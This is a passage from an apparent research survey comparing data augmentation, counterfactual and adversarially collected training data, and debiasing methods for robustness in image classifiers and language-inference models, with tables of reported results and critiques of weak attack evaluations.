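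| Test | None | AugMix | RandAugment | PixMix | DeepAugment | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, error | 30.54 | 15.24 | 19.65 | 10.57 | 31.92 | 30.50 |
| ImageNet-C, error | 69.37 | 69.34 | 66.88 | 61.51 | 56.68 | 75.52 |
| PACS, accuracy | 79.8 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 64.4 | 83.7 |
| OfficeHome, accuracy | 68.2 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 44.7 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ attack, error | 77.67 | 70.68 | 76.30 | 65.24 | 91.07 | 91.13 |
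| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ attack, error | 98.48 | 99.57 | 99.86 | 99.46 | 100.00 | 99.97 |

PixMix had by far the lowest error on CIFAR-10-C. It also raised in-domain accuracy from 90.25% to 95.75%, but that accounts for only about a quarter of its 20-point gain on CIFAR-10-C.

On new domains, PixMix made no real difference on PACS and lowered accuracy on OfficeHome by 4.5 points. Style augmentation did best on PACS, probably because its domains differ mainly in style and repainted images teach a network to ignore style. On OfficeHome it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, perhaps because texture helps distinguish everyday objects.

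*The Many Faces of Robustness* also suggests that the benefit of augmentation depends on how the test images differ from the training images. On ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, DeepAugment lowered a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 57.8%, and combining it with AugMix lowered it to 53.2%. On a task of recognising types of shop from street photographs, networks trained on North American images did far worse in France. Error on the French images was 56.7% without these augmentations, 55.4% with AugMix and 59.1% with DeepAugment. French shops have different architecture and signs, which distorting North American photographs cannot reproduce.

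DeepAugment's 15-point loss on PACS is surprising after its success on ImageNet-R, which also contains paintings and cartoons. PACS is a much smaller dataset, so heavy distortion may do more harm there, but Yoo and Yoon didn't investigate the cause.

### Small gains against weak attacks

PixMix cut the error under the $\ell_2$ attack from 77.67% to 65.24%. About 36% of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack stayed correct, compared with 25% for ordinary training. PixMix therefore made the network less sensitive to these perturbations as well as more accurate. With RandAugment, the share was also 25%, so its small gain under attack came entirely from higher in-domain accuracy.

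Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, with the usual limit of 8/255, every augmentation did slightly worse than ordinary training. This attack allows much larger changes than the $\ell_2$ attack, which had a limit of 0.5. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. The $\ell_2$ attack was also weaker than its limit implies. Yoo and Yoon report using 20 steps of size 0.0125, which can move an image at most 0.25 from where the attack starts. A stronger $\ell_2$ attack with the same limit would probably have reduced the accuracy of all the networks, including the one trained with PixMix.

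Hendrycks and colleagues had found a similar benefit from PixMix against attacks with a small $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2/255, where it cut CIFAR-10 error from 91.3% to 82.1%. Mixup raised the error slightly, to 93.3%. On ImageNet, attacks with the same limit reduced every method's accuracy to zero. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still had 44% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a limit four times as large.

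### An explanation from flat minima

DeepAugment slightly raised the error on CIFAR-10-C but had the lowest error of the five methods on ImageNet-C. Yoo and Yoon attribute this difference to how close the augmented images are to the originals. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, only 0.01% of DeepAugment's images were within a distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 9.9% of AugMix's. On ImageNet, where larger images make the distances larger, about 1.1% of each method's images were within a distance of 40.

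They argue that nearby images lead training to a flat minimum, a set of parameters around which the loss hardly changes. For small changes, a network's output responds almost linearly both to its input and to its parameters. Let $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ be the matrices that describe these two responses. A change $\Delta$ in the parameters then has the same effect as a change $\delta$ in the input if

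$$J_\theta\,\Delta = J_x\,\delta.$$

Suppose a network has low loss on every input within a distance $\gamma$ of each training image. Any parameter change that is equivalent to such an input change also leaves the loss low. This covers all parameter changes up to the size

$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\sigma^{x}_{\min}}{\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}}\,\gamma,$$

where $\sigma^{x}_{\min}$ measures the weakest response to the input and $\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}$ the strongest response to the parameters. On CIFAR-100, Yoo and Yoon measured these as 0.20 and 52.56, so the flat region that the argument guarantees has a radius about 260 times smaller than $\gamma$. They then use an existing theorem in which flatter minima give a lower upper bound on the error under a different distribution.

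The argument holds only if augmented images fill the region around each original in every direction. Rotating, recolouring and blending produce only some kinds of change, and Yoo and Yoon measured only how far the new images were from the originals. If AugMix led to low loss throughout such a region, no attack within it could succeed, but the $\ell_2$ attack fooled the AugMix network on most images.

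The theorem is also of little use for large shifts. Its bound includes a term for the difference between the source and target distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1. Photographs and sketches are easy to tell apart, so the term is close to 1 for them, and the bound allows an error of almost 100% however flat the minimum is.

### Results that do not fit

Several of Yoo and Yoon's own results conflict with their account. Style augmentation produced no images near the originals on CIFAR-100 and almost none on ImageNet, but it was the best method on PACS. PixMix produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix on CIFAR-100, yet it had a lower error on corrupted images and under the $\ell_2$ attack. Nearly all of PixMix's nearby images were almost exact copies of the originals (0.12% of its images were within 0.5 of the original, and 0.11% were within 0.01), so a network can't learn much from them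 about the surrounding region.

On tinyImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix led to flatter minima than ordinary training but raised the error under the $\ell_2$ attack by 1 to 6 points. On CIFAR-10, the DeepAugment network was the flattest of all on one of the three flatness measures, scoring 66.89 compared with 166.72 for ordinary training (lower is flatter), but its error under the $\ell_2$ attack was 13 points higher.

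Combining DeepAugment with style augmentation gave an error of 24.84% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 30.54% for ordinary training, although neither method helped noticeably alone. Yoo and Yoon had expected little from this combination because both methods leave the area around CIFAR images empty. Combining AugMix with style augmentation gave an error of 19.02%, better than style augmentation alone but worse than AugMix alone.

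With only five methods, a few such exceptions make the pattern unconvincing. Flatness may still matter in other settings. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that more robust adversarially trained networks tended to have flatter minima, but it measured how flat the loss was on attacked images. Yoo and Yoon's results don't show that ordinary augmentation has the same effect.

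### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

Another explanation concerns which parts of an image a network relies on. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Random noise has much more high-frequency content than a natural photograph, and blur removes high-frequency content. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

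*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared four ways of training on CIFAR-10. The table gives percent accuracy on four corruptions and the average over all 15.

| Training | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.7 | 56.8 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| With Gaussian noise | 92.3 | 80.5 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 82.9 |
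| Adversarial | 82.8 | 80.2 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 81.0 |
| AutoAugment | 78.3 | 76.2 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 86.1 |

Training on noisy images makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend more on low frequencies. This helps with noise and blur, which corrupt fine detail, but hurts with fog and low contrast, which affect low frequencies. Adversarial training had a similar effect. To test the explanation more directly, Yin and colleagues removed high frequencies from images before passing them to a network. Accuracy rose to 74.5% on shot noise and 87.7% on glass blur, but fell to 81.9% on fog and 69.2% on contrast.

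The account works less well for low frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, which should have protected against fog just as training on high-frequency noise protects against noise. Instead, accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry most of the information in natural images.

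With its varied operations, AutoAugment avoided most of these trade-offs, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast changes. AugMix and PixMix also combine many kinds of change, and this variety may explain their success better than how closely their images resemble the originals. However, *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) found that AugMix protected a CIFAR-10 network at only some middle and high frequencies, and that adding wave patterns to the training images made it less sensitive at all frequencies.

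None of this stops an attacker. Attacks on an ordinary network produce more high-frequency changes than natural images contain, so researchers had tried to remove these changes with JPEG compression. But Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network was sensitive to changes at all but the very lowest frequencies, so an attacker who can't use one range of frequencies can use another.

### Soft labels and misleading robustness gains

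Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, trained a large CIFAR-10 network with each of ten augmentations and attacked it with PGD. Accuracy under attack was 0.43% with ordinary training, 3.72% with RandAugment, 4.75% with AugMix and 6.22% with Mixup. Only two variants of Mixup exceeded 10%, and the better one reached 13.73%. AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 44.01% to 67.14%, even though it added hardly any resistance to attack.

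Wang and colleagues traced most of Mixup's advantage to its labels. They gave the other methods soft labels, which assign most of the probability to the right class and split the rest equally among the other classes. Reported robust accuracy rose from 3.75% to 44.15% for AugMix, from 6.37% to 43.48% for RandAugment and from 4.60% to 16.67% without augmentation. In-domain accuracy barely changed.

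These scores match the paper's results for FGSM, the one-step attack. Under PGD, the network trained with RandAugment and soft labels scored 22.11%, about half its FGSM score. Wang and colleagues give no PGD result for AugMix with soft labels alone.

Even 22% would be a large improvement, but their PGD attack seems to have been weak. PGD should normally fool a network at least as often as FGSM, but their RandAugment network on CIFAR-100 scored 11.32% under PGD and 4.18% under FGSM. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that they used for comparison scored 68.00% under PGD and 48.95% under FGSM. They didn't use AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes as a popular benchmark for adversarial robustness.

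The problem with soft labels had already shown up under stronger attacks. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that soft labels improved robustness against FGSM and several other attacks. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Fu, Chen and colleagues trained the same type of network that Wang and colleagues later used. They used no adversarial training and very soft labels, which gave 19% to the right class and 9% to each of the nine others. The network scored 67.17% under FGSM and 74.83% under 20-step PGD, but only 6.86% under one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD and 0.15% under an attack that chooses its starting points more carefully.

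The loss function helps to explain the false robustness. Let $M_i$ be the margin by which the network's output for the right class exceeds its output for another class $i$. With $K$ classes and softness $\alpha$, the loss is

$$\ell = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_i M_i + \log\Big(1+\sum_i e^{-M_i}\Big).$$

With ordinary labels, $\alpha$ is zero, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. With soft labels, the first term penalises large margins, so training settles on a moderate one. For the labels above, the best margin is $\ln(0.19/0.09)$, or about 0.75. The outputs end up in a narrow range, and the gradient often leads an attack in a direction where it gets stuck. Fu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why, but larger steps and different starting points made the attacks succeed.

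For their clearest evidence, they computed PGD perturbations on an ordinary network and applied them to the other networks. The soft-label network got 8.15% right, while two adversarially trained networks got 85% or more. Perturbations that fool the soft-label network therefore exist, but PGD had failed to find them using that network's own gradient. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately combined soft labels with one-step adversarial training to build a network that looks more robust than it is.

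Most of the 44.15% for AugMix would therefore probably disappear under AutoAttack, though Wang and colleagues don't state how soft their labels were, and Fu and colleagues didn't combine soft labels with AugMix. The same doubt applies to Wang and colleagues' own method, which adds perturbations from a generator trained in advance to fool classifiers with random weights. Combined with AugMix, soft labels and random erasing of image patches, it reached 48.83% under PGD and 92.29% in-domain.

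### Augmentation without adversarial training

The evidence for augmentation is strongest on corrupted images. In its original tests, AugMix cut CIFAR-10-C error, averaged over four network designs, from 29.0% to 12.5%, compared with 23.5% for Mixup and 27.2% for adversarial training. The benefit seems to extend to real photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry pictures.

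The choice of augmentation for new domains should depend on how they are likely to differ from the training data. Changing textures and styles can prepare a network for paintings or cartoons, but a network that has to recognise French shops probably needs photographs of them. Against attacks, PixMix and AugMix offer at most some resistance to very small perturbations. At the standard $\ell_\infty$ limit, none of these augmentations is a substitute for adversarial training.

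## Rewritten and adversarially collected text examples

Almost all the image augmentations above change the picture but keep its label. With text, researchers have also edited examples just enough to change their labels. Others have paid people to write examples that fool a current model. On language inference and question answering, training on either kind of data has not reliably given higher accuracy on new domains than training on the same number of ordinary examples.

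### A small edit that flips the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and negative ones into positive ones, without making unnecessary changes. Counterfactually augmented data combines original examples with edited versions like these. In one review, "worst" became "wildest" in the phrase "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie", and the rating rose from 3 stars to 8.

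Reversing a review's label while leaving a word in place should weaken a shortcut based on that word. Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review. Suppose 100 reviews contain the word, 70 of them negative and 30 positive. If editors rewrite all 100 to reverse their sentiment but keep "horror", they add 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones. The word now appears in 100 reviews of each kind, so it no longer predicts the label.

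Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model either on 1,707 original reviews plus one edited version of each or on about 3,400 original reviews. They tested the models on product reviews, tweets and business reviews. The table gives percent accuracy for BERT and for naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts.

| Test | BERT, originals | BERT, with edits | Naive Bayes, originals | Naive Bayes, with edits |
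|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 80.0 | 85.1 | 66.9 | 82.6 |
| Twitter | 79.3 | 82.9 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| Yelp | 85.3 | 89.4 | 77.5 | 89.6 |

Training on the edited reviews gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and test. Both training sets were the same size, so the gain doesn't come from having more examples. BERT's in-domain accuracy fell from 90.2% to 88.5%.

For language inference, workers rewrote 1,666 SNLI pairs in four ways each. They edited the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, then did the same with the premise. For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails "Students are indoors", and a worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field". With the originals, this made about 8,300 pairs. Each original hypothesis appeared with all three labels, so it could no longer be used alone to predict the label. A model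 given only hypotheses reached 44.0% accuracy on the SNLI test set when trained on these pairs, compared with 60.2% when trained on 8,300 ordinary ones.

BERT also improved on pairs with edited premises, from 44.6% to 64.6%, but its in-domain accuracy fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. These gains are weak evidence about accuracy in new domains, because the same kind of editing produced both the training and test pairs.

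Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the originals alone, which were a fifth as many. They then tested it on MultiNLI. Adding the edits to the originals improved accuracy, but 8,300 ordinary pairs did just as well. On one of the Stress tests, which appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, adding the edits lowered accuracy.

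Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in paying for such edits, since earlier work had found that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one.

### Features that the editors left alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that the mechanism that stops a model from using shortcuts also stops it from using useful features. In their example, a premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". "Two" now appears with both labels, so the model has no reason to use it. But "two" is a useful feature, because changing it to "three" would also have made the original hypothesis false.

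They formalised this with a linear classifier. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input has defining features $x_r$ and shortcut features $x_s$, each with Gaussian noise around a class mean:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\sigma_s^2 I).$$

An ideal edit moves all the defining features to the mean of the opposite class, a shift of $-2y\mu_r$, and leaves the shortcut $x_s$ unchanged. The classifier then gives the shortcut a weight of zero. If the edit moves only some of the defining features, the classifier also gives the unedited ones a weight of zero.

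Suppose a hypothetical classifier uses two defining features and one shortcut, each with a mean of 1 in the positive class and a noise variance of 1. Without edits, the classifier weights all three equally, and its accuracy is about 88% in a new domain where the shortcut is pure noise. Training on edits to both defining features raises accuracy to 92%, because the classifier then ignores the shortcut. Training on edits to only one of them lowers accuracy from 88% to 84%, because the classifier then ignores both the shortcut and the other defining feature.

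Joshi and He found the same pattern in the edited SNLI pairs. They sorted the edits into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words and changing a negation, and trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type. The model trained on insertions got 79.3% right on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for the model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs. But it did worse than that model on replaced words (67.8% vs. 75.2%) and negations (55.0% vs. 69.3%).

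Although the edits weakened the shortcut in the hypothesis, they strengthened two others. Workers often added a negation to create a contradiction, so negation predicted contradiction even more strongly than in SNLI. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, training with the edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, and training without it gave 63.3%. The proportion of entailments also rose among pairs whose sentences share nearly all their words.

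This account may also explain why results were better on film reviews. A review usually expresses its opinion in several places, so an editor has to change many of them, whereas changing one word can reverse an inference label. The effect of edited data also depends on the strength of the model. On MultiNLI, it made almost no difference to BERT (60.2% compared with 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text and may already have learned much of what it could have learned from the edits.

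### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people try to write examples that a model gets wrong, and they see its answers as they write. Adversarial NLI was collected this way, and researchers hoped that such data would also be good for training.

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which workers wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage. Some tried to fool the model BERT, some tried to fool another model, ELECTRA, and the rest saw no model. The first two groups earned a bonus for each question the model answered wrongly.

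The researchers then built three training sets of 11,330 questions each from the same passages. One had only questions that fooled BERT, one had a random sample of all the questions workers wrote while trying to fool it, and one had ordinary questions. The table gives the percentage of exact matches, averaged over three adversarial test sets from earlier work and over 12 other question-answering datasets.

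| Training questions | BERT, adversarial | BERT, other | RoBERTa, adversarial | RoBERTa, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random adversarial | 19.5 | 30.2 | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa considerably on adversarial tests, but training on ordinary questions gave both models better average scores on other tests. The main exception was DROP, on which RoBERTa scored 34.1% after training on questions that fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. DROP was also collected adversarially, and it requires arithmetic, which the adversarial training questions tested more often than the ordinary ones did.

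Most of the loss comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. RoBERTa scored only 1.3 points lower on the 12 datasets when trained on the random adversarial questions than when trained on ordinary ones, but 5.9 points lower when trained on the fooling questions. One likely reason is that the fooling questions were less varied. Workers seem to have learned that BERT was good with dates, so only 50 of 1,130 held-out fooling questions began with "when", compared with 148 ordinary ones. Wrong labels may also have contributed. If a worker marked the wrong answer, a model that answered correctly would appear to be fooled, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

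### Generated adversarial questions

Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, got better results by adding adversarial questions to ordinary ones instead of replacing the ordinary ones. They started with SQuAD, which has about 88,000 ordinary questions, and AdversarialQA, which has 30,000 questions that people wrote to fool three models. They trained a text generator on questions from both and used it to write hundreds of thousands more.

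Many generated questions didn't match their intended answers, so Bartolo and colleagues checked them with six question-answering models. They kept a question if at least five of the models gave the intended answer. If fewer did but at least two agreed on some answer, they used that answer as the label, and otherwise they discarded the question. This check mattered more than the number of questions. In one test on the hardest part of AdversarialQA, a model scored 25.2% when trained on 566,730 unchecked questions and 36.0% when trained on 380,785 questions that had passed both this check and a filter on the answers.

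The final experiment measured adversarial robustness and out-of-domain accuracy on the same models. Crowdworkers tried to fool each model with new questions, and an expert confirmed every success. They fooled a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA 17.6% of the time, but 8.8% of the time when it had first been trained on 314,811 generated questions. Those questions also improved results on nine of 12 question-answering datasets.

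Adding another 1.5 million generated questions about new passages raised the fooling rate to 12.3%, so more data of this kind didn't always help. It is also unclear how much of the improvement on other datasets came from the adversarial style. The right comparison would have been a model trained on SQuAD, AdversarialQA and the same number of ordinary generated questions.

### Small changes to the wording

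People who write new questions have far more freedom than software that swaps words or letters. Few studies test the same text models both against such software and on new domains. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) notes that two earlier methods perturbed word vectors during training and improved generalisation, but that their papers didn't discuss robustness.

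*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) introduced A2T, a form of adversarial training with an attack fast enough to run during training. A2T made models more resistant to several kinds of attack, and it could also improve in-domain accuracy, accuracy on new domains or both. Adversarial training on images, by contrast, usually lowers in-domain accuracy. However, the limits on how much an attack can change text and images aren't comparable, and a text attack that produces fluent sentences may act partly as ordinary data augmentation.

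Language models released since then are still sensitive to changes that a reader would barely notice. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. They altered the layout of prompts, or inserted typing mistakes, markup and invisible characters. Layout changes lowered accuracy by more than one point in 19 combinations of model and task, and the other changes did so in 16. Zhou and colleagues selected tasks with such drops, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. The changes were also random, so they were a milder test than an attack, and much larger models may react differently.

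Adding varied prompts to the training data doesn't reliably make a model less sensitive to how a prompt is written. According to Zhou and colleagues, Seleznyov and colleagues tried this in 2025 on 52 tasks with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters, and found no consistent improvement. Zhou and colleagues propose a correction that needs no labelled examples. For example, if typing mistakes lower a model's score for the answer "yes" by 0.5 on average, adding back a constant can restore many of the answers that would otherwise change. They report that the correction works only under some conditions, since a constant can't repair errors that go in both directions.

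### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write the edits much more cheaply than people can, and the edits don't have to be small. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated reviews with larger changes and more varied language. Training on these reviews improved sentiment classification both in-domain and on new domains, and in some settings they worked better than edits by people.

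A generated edit is useful only if it changes the label. Otherwise, it adds a mislabeled example to the training set. *iFlip* (2026) gives a language model repeated feedback on its edits, and the resulting edits changed the label nearly twice as often as those from methods that make a single attempt.

The effect of such edits on accuracy still depends on the task and the language. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained models on generated edits in several languages and tested them on human-written edits. On topic classification, accuracy generally rose in every language. On natural language inference, it fell in English, as the earlier results would suggest, but rose in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Models are usually weaker in these languages, so they may have had more to learn from the edits. Most of this research trains fairly small models, and *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that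 fine-tuning large language models on counterfactual data has received limited attention.

### Number, variety or difficulty

The variety of the training data best explains these results. The 8,300 edited and original SNLI pairs contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, while 8,300 ordinary pairs contained 60,200. An edited pair repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a new pair does. When Joshi and He increased the number of edit types but kept the training set at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. Edited data beat ordinary SNLI data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, probably because further edits repeated the same few types.

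Difficult examples can also be varied if collection goes on long enough. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) collected language inference examples about ten paragraphs over 20 rounds. They retrained the model after each round, so workers had to keep finding new weaknesses, and other workers checked every label. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but by the end the adversarial data led to 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test about the same paragraphs. In samples of equal size, the adversarial examples used a wider range of words and contained weaker shortcuts. On HANS and MultiNLI, however, neither kind of data gave a clear advantage, so the benefit didn't extend beyond the ten paragraphs.

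*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on SNLI pairs. It replaced up to 1,500 of the pairs with other examples, keeping the total at 10,000. The researchers inspected 50 replacements of each kind, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10 and counted wrong labels. The last two columns give percent accuracy on new domains.

| Replacements | Difficulty | Wrong labels | Harder tests | Easier tests |
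|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8 | 4% | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| SNLI pairs the model got wrong | 5.9 | 54% | 59.4 | 78.6 |
| SNLI pairs the model was unsure about | 5.3 | 24% | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| Generated, short and simple | 3.4 | 4% | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Generated, long and complex | 4.5 | 12% | 60.9 | 82.2 |

The most difficult replacements didn't help, probably because over half had wrong labels. Replacements the model was merely unsure about helped a little on the harder tests. The short generated pairs were easier than SNLI but gave the largest gain on the easier tests. Their variety may explain this gain, since SNLI's premises all describe photographs and the generated pairs covered many other subjects. When the researchers trained on the more varied MultiNLI instead, generated data no longer helped on the easier tests, which supports this explanation.

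On the harder tests, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by more than any of the replacements restored. Before any training on SNLI, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on these tests, higher than it scored after fine-tuning with any of the replacements. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 76.9% to 65.9% on the same tests after fine-tuning, and long generated pairs raised it only to 68.7%. On the easier tests, fine-tuning lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.0% to 79.6%, and the short generated pairs recovered the whole loss.

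## Debiasing language inference models and bird classifiers

Debiasing uses the data researchers already have, rather than rewriting examples or collecting new ones. If researchers know which shortcut a model is likely to use, they can make the model learn less from the examples that the shortcut gets right. This has raised accuracy where the shortcut fails, both on HANS and on pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds, but it has usually lowered in-domain accuracy somewhat.

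### Training alongside a bias-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained two models. The first, a bias-only model, received only features that carry the shortcut. For word overlap in MultiNLI, it was a linear classifier with five features, such as whether every hypothesis word also appears in the premise. They then froze this model and trained the main model, BERT, on the two models' combined prediction. At test time they used BERT alone.

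Let $b$ be the bias-only model's probabilities for the three labels and $p$ the main model's. The simplest combination, a product of experts, multiplies them and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b).$$

In an invented example, a pair's hypothesis reuses the premise's words. The bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each, while the untrained main model gives each label 1/3. The combined probability of entailment is then 0.90. The pair's influence on the main model depends on how far the combined probability of the right label falls short of 1. If the right label is entailment, the shortfall is 0.10, compared with 0.67 in ordinary training, so the pair has about 15% of its usual influence. If the right label is neutral, the shortfall is 0.95, so the pair has more influence than usual.

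A weakness of the product is that the main model can learn to cancel out the bias-only model. Clark and colleagues showed this by adding two tokens to each hypothesis. The first usually indicated the correct label, and the second showed when the first was random. When the first token was random, a model that didn't use the shortcut should have given the label that token indicated a probability of 33%, but the model trained with the product gave it 22.5%.

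The learned-mixin method therefore lets training decide how much to trust the bias-only model on each example:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + g(x)\log b), \qquad g(x)\ge 0.$$

The main model's last hidden layer determines $g(x)$. In the example above, $g=2$ raises the combined probability of entailment to 99.4%, so the pair has about a hundredth of its usual influence. But $g=0$ brings back ordinary training, and the main model can reach it by learning the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

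$$R = w\,H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)\big), \qquad H(z)=-\sum_j z_j\log z_j.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally likely, and $w$ sets the penalty's strength. In the example, the entropy is 1.10 for $g=0$, 0.39 for $g=1$ and 0.04 for $g=2$, so the penalty pushes $g$ up. The learned-mixin with this penalty is called LMH, which Gokhale and colleagues used to debias language inference models.

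The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent. Reweighting is a simpler method that multiplies each example's loss by one minus the probability the bias-only model gives the correct label.

| Training | HANS | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40 | 84.24 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 83.54 |
| Product of experts | 67.92 | 82.97 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.00 | 84.29 |
| LMH | 66.15 | 83.97 |

These scores cover both halves of HANS, unlike those of Le Bras and colleagues. LMH gained less than four points and did worse than reweighting, even though Clark and colleagues had chosen its penalty strength on the test set. They also saw large differences between runs. LMH helped much more on questions about images when the most common answers differed between training and testing, raising accuracy from 39.18% to 52.05%.

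### Avoiding the loss in-domain

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) found in *Mind the Trade-off* that the product of experts loses in-domain accuracy largely because of the examples that the bias-only model solves. The main model gets little training signal from these examples, which effectively shrinks the training set. Putting the bias-only model back at test time restored MultiNLI accuracy but made the HANS score poor again.

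Their own method keeps every example and makes the model less confident on those with a shortcut. They first trained BERT normally, as a teacher. They then softened its probabilities $t$ for each example and trained a second BERT on the result:

$$s_j = \frac{t_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k t_k^{\,1-\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the bias-only model's probability for the right label. If the teacher gives 98%, 1% and 1% and $\beta$ is 0.9, the new targets are about 44%, 28% and 28%. The second BERT still learns which label is best, but it learns not to be sure. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the targets hardly change.

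HANS accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The product did equally well on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the MultiNLI test set. Some of the gain came from distillation itself rather than from correcting for the shortcut, since a second BERT trained on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities reached 64.4% on HANS.

The method needs enough examples where the shortcut fails. Utama and colleagues also tested it on pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to tell whether the two mean the same thing. Word overlap alone gives the right answer for almost 80% of the training pairs. On test pairs with similar words but different meanings, the method raised accuracy only from 9.8% to 19.8%. The learned-mixin reached 51.7%, but its accuracy on true paraphrases with similar words fell from 96.9% to 69.7%, so its gain may come mostly from answering "different" more often.

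Removing one shortcut can also make a model worse on tests of other shortcuts. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used the product against word overlap and raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%. But accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.1% on a test of misleading cues in the hypothesis, and the average on four general datasets fell by 1.4 points. A product that targeted three shortcuts at once scored 61.5% on HANS, below ordinary BERT. Combining the predictions of three separately debiased models worked better, scoring 72.5% on HANS with no loss on the general datasets, but it requires running three models.

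Product-of-experts training is still in use. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that it performs as well as ordinary training in-domain while reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut.

### Waterbirds

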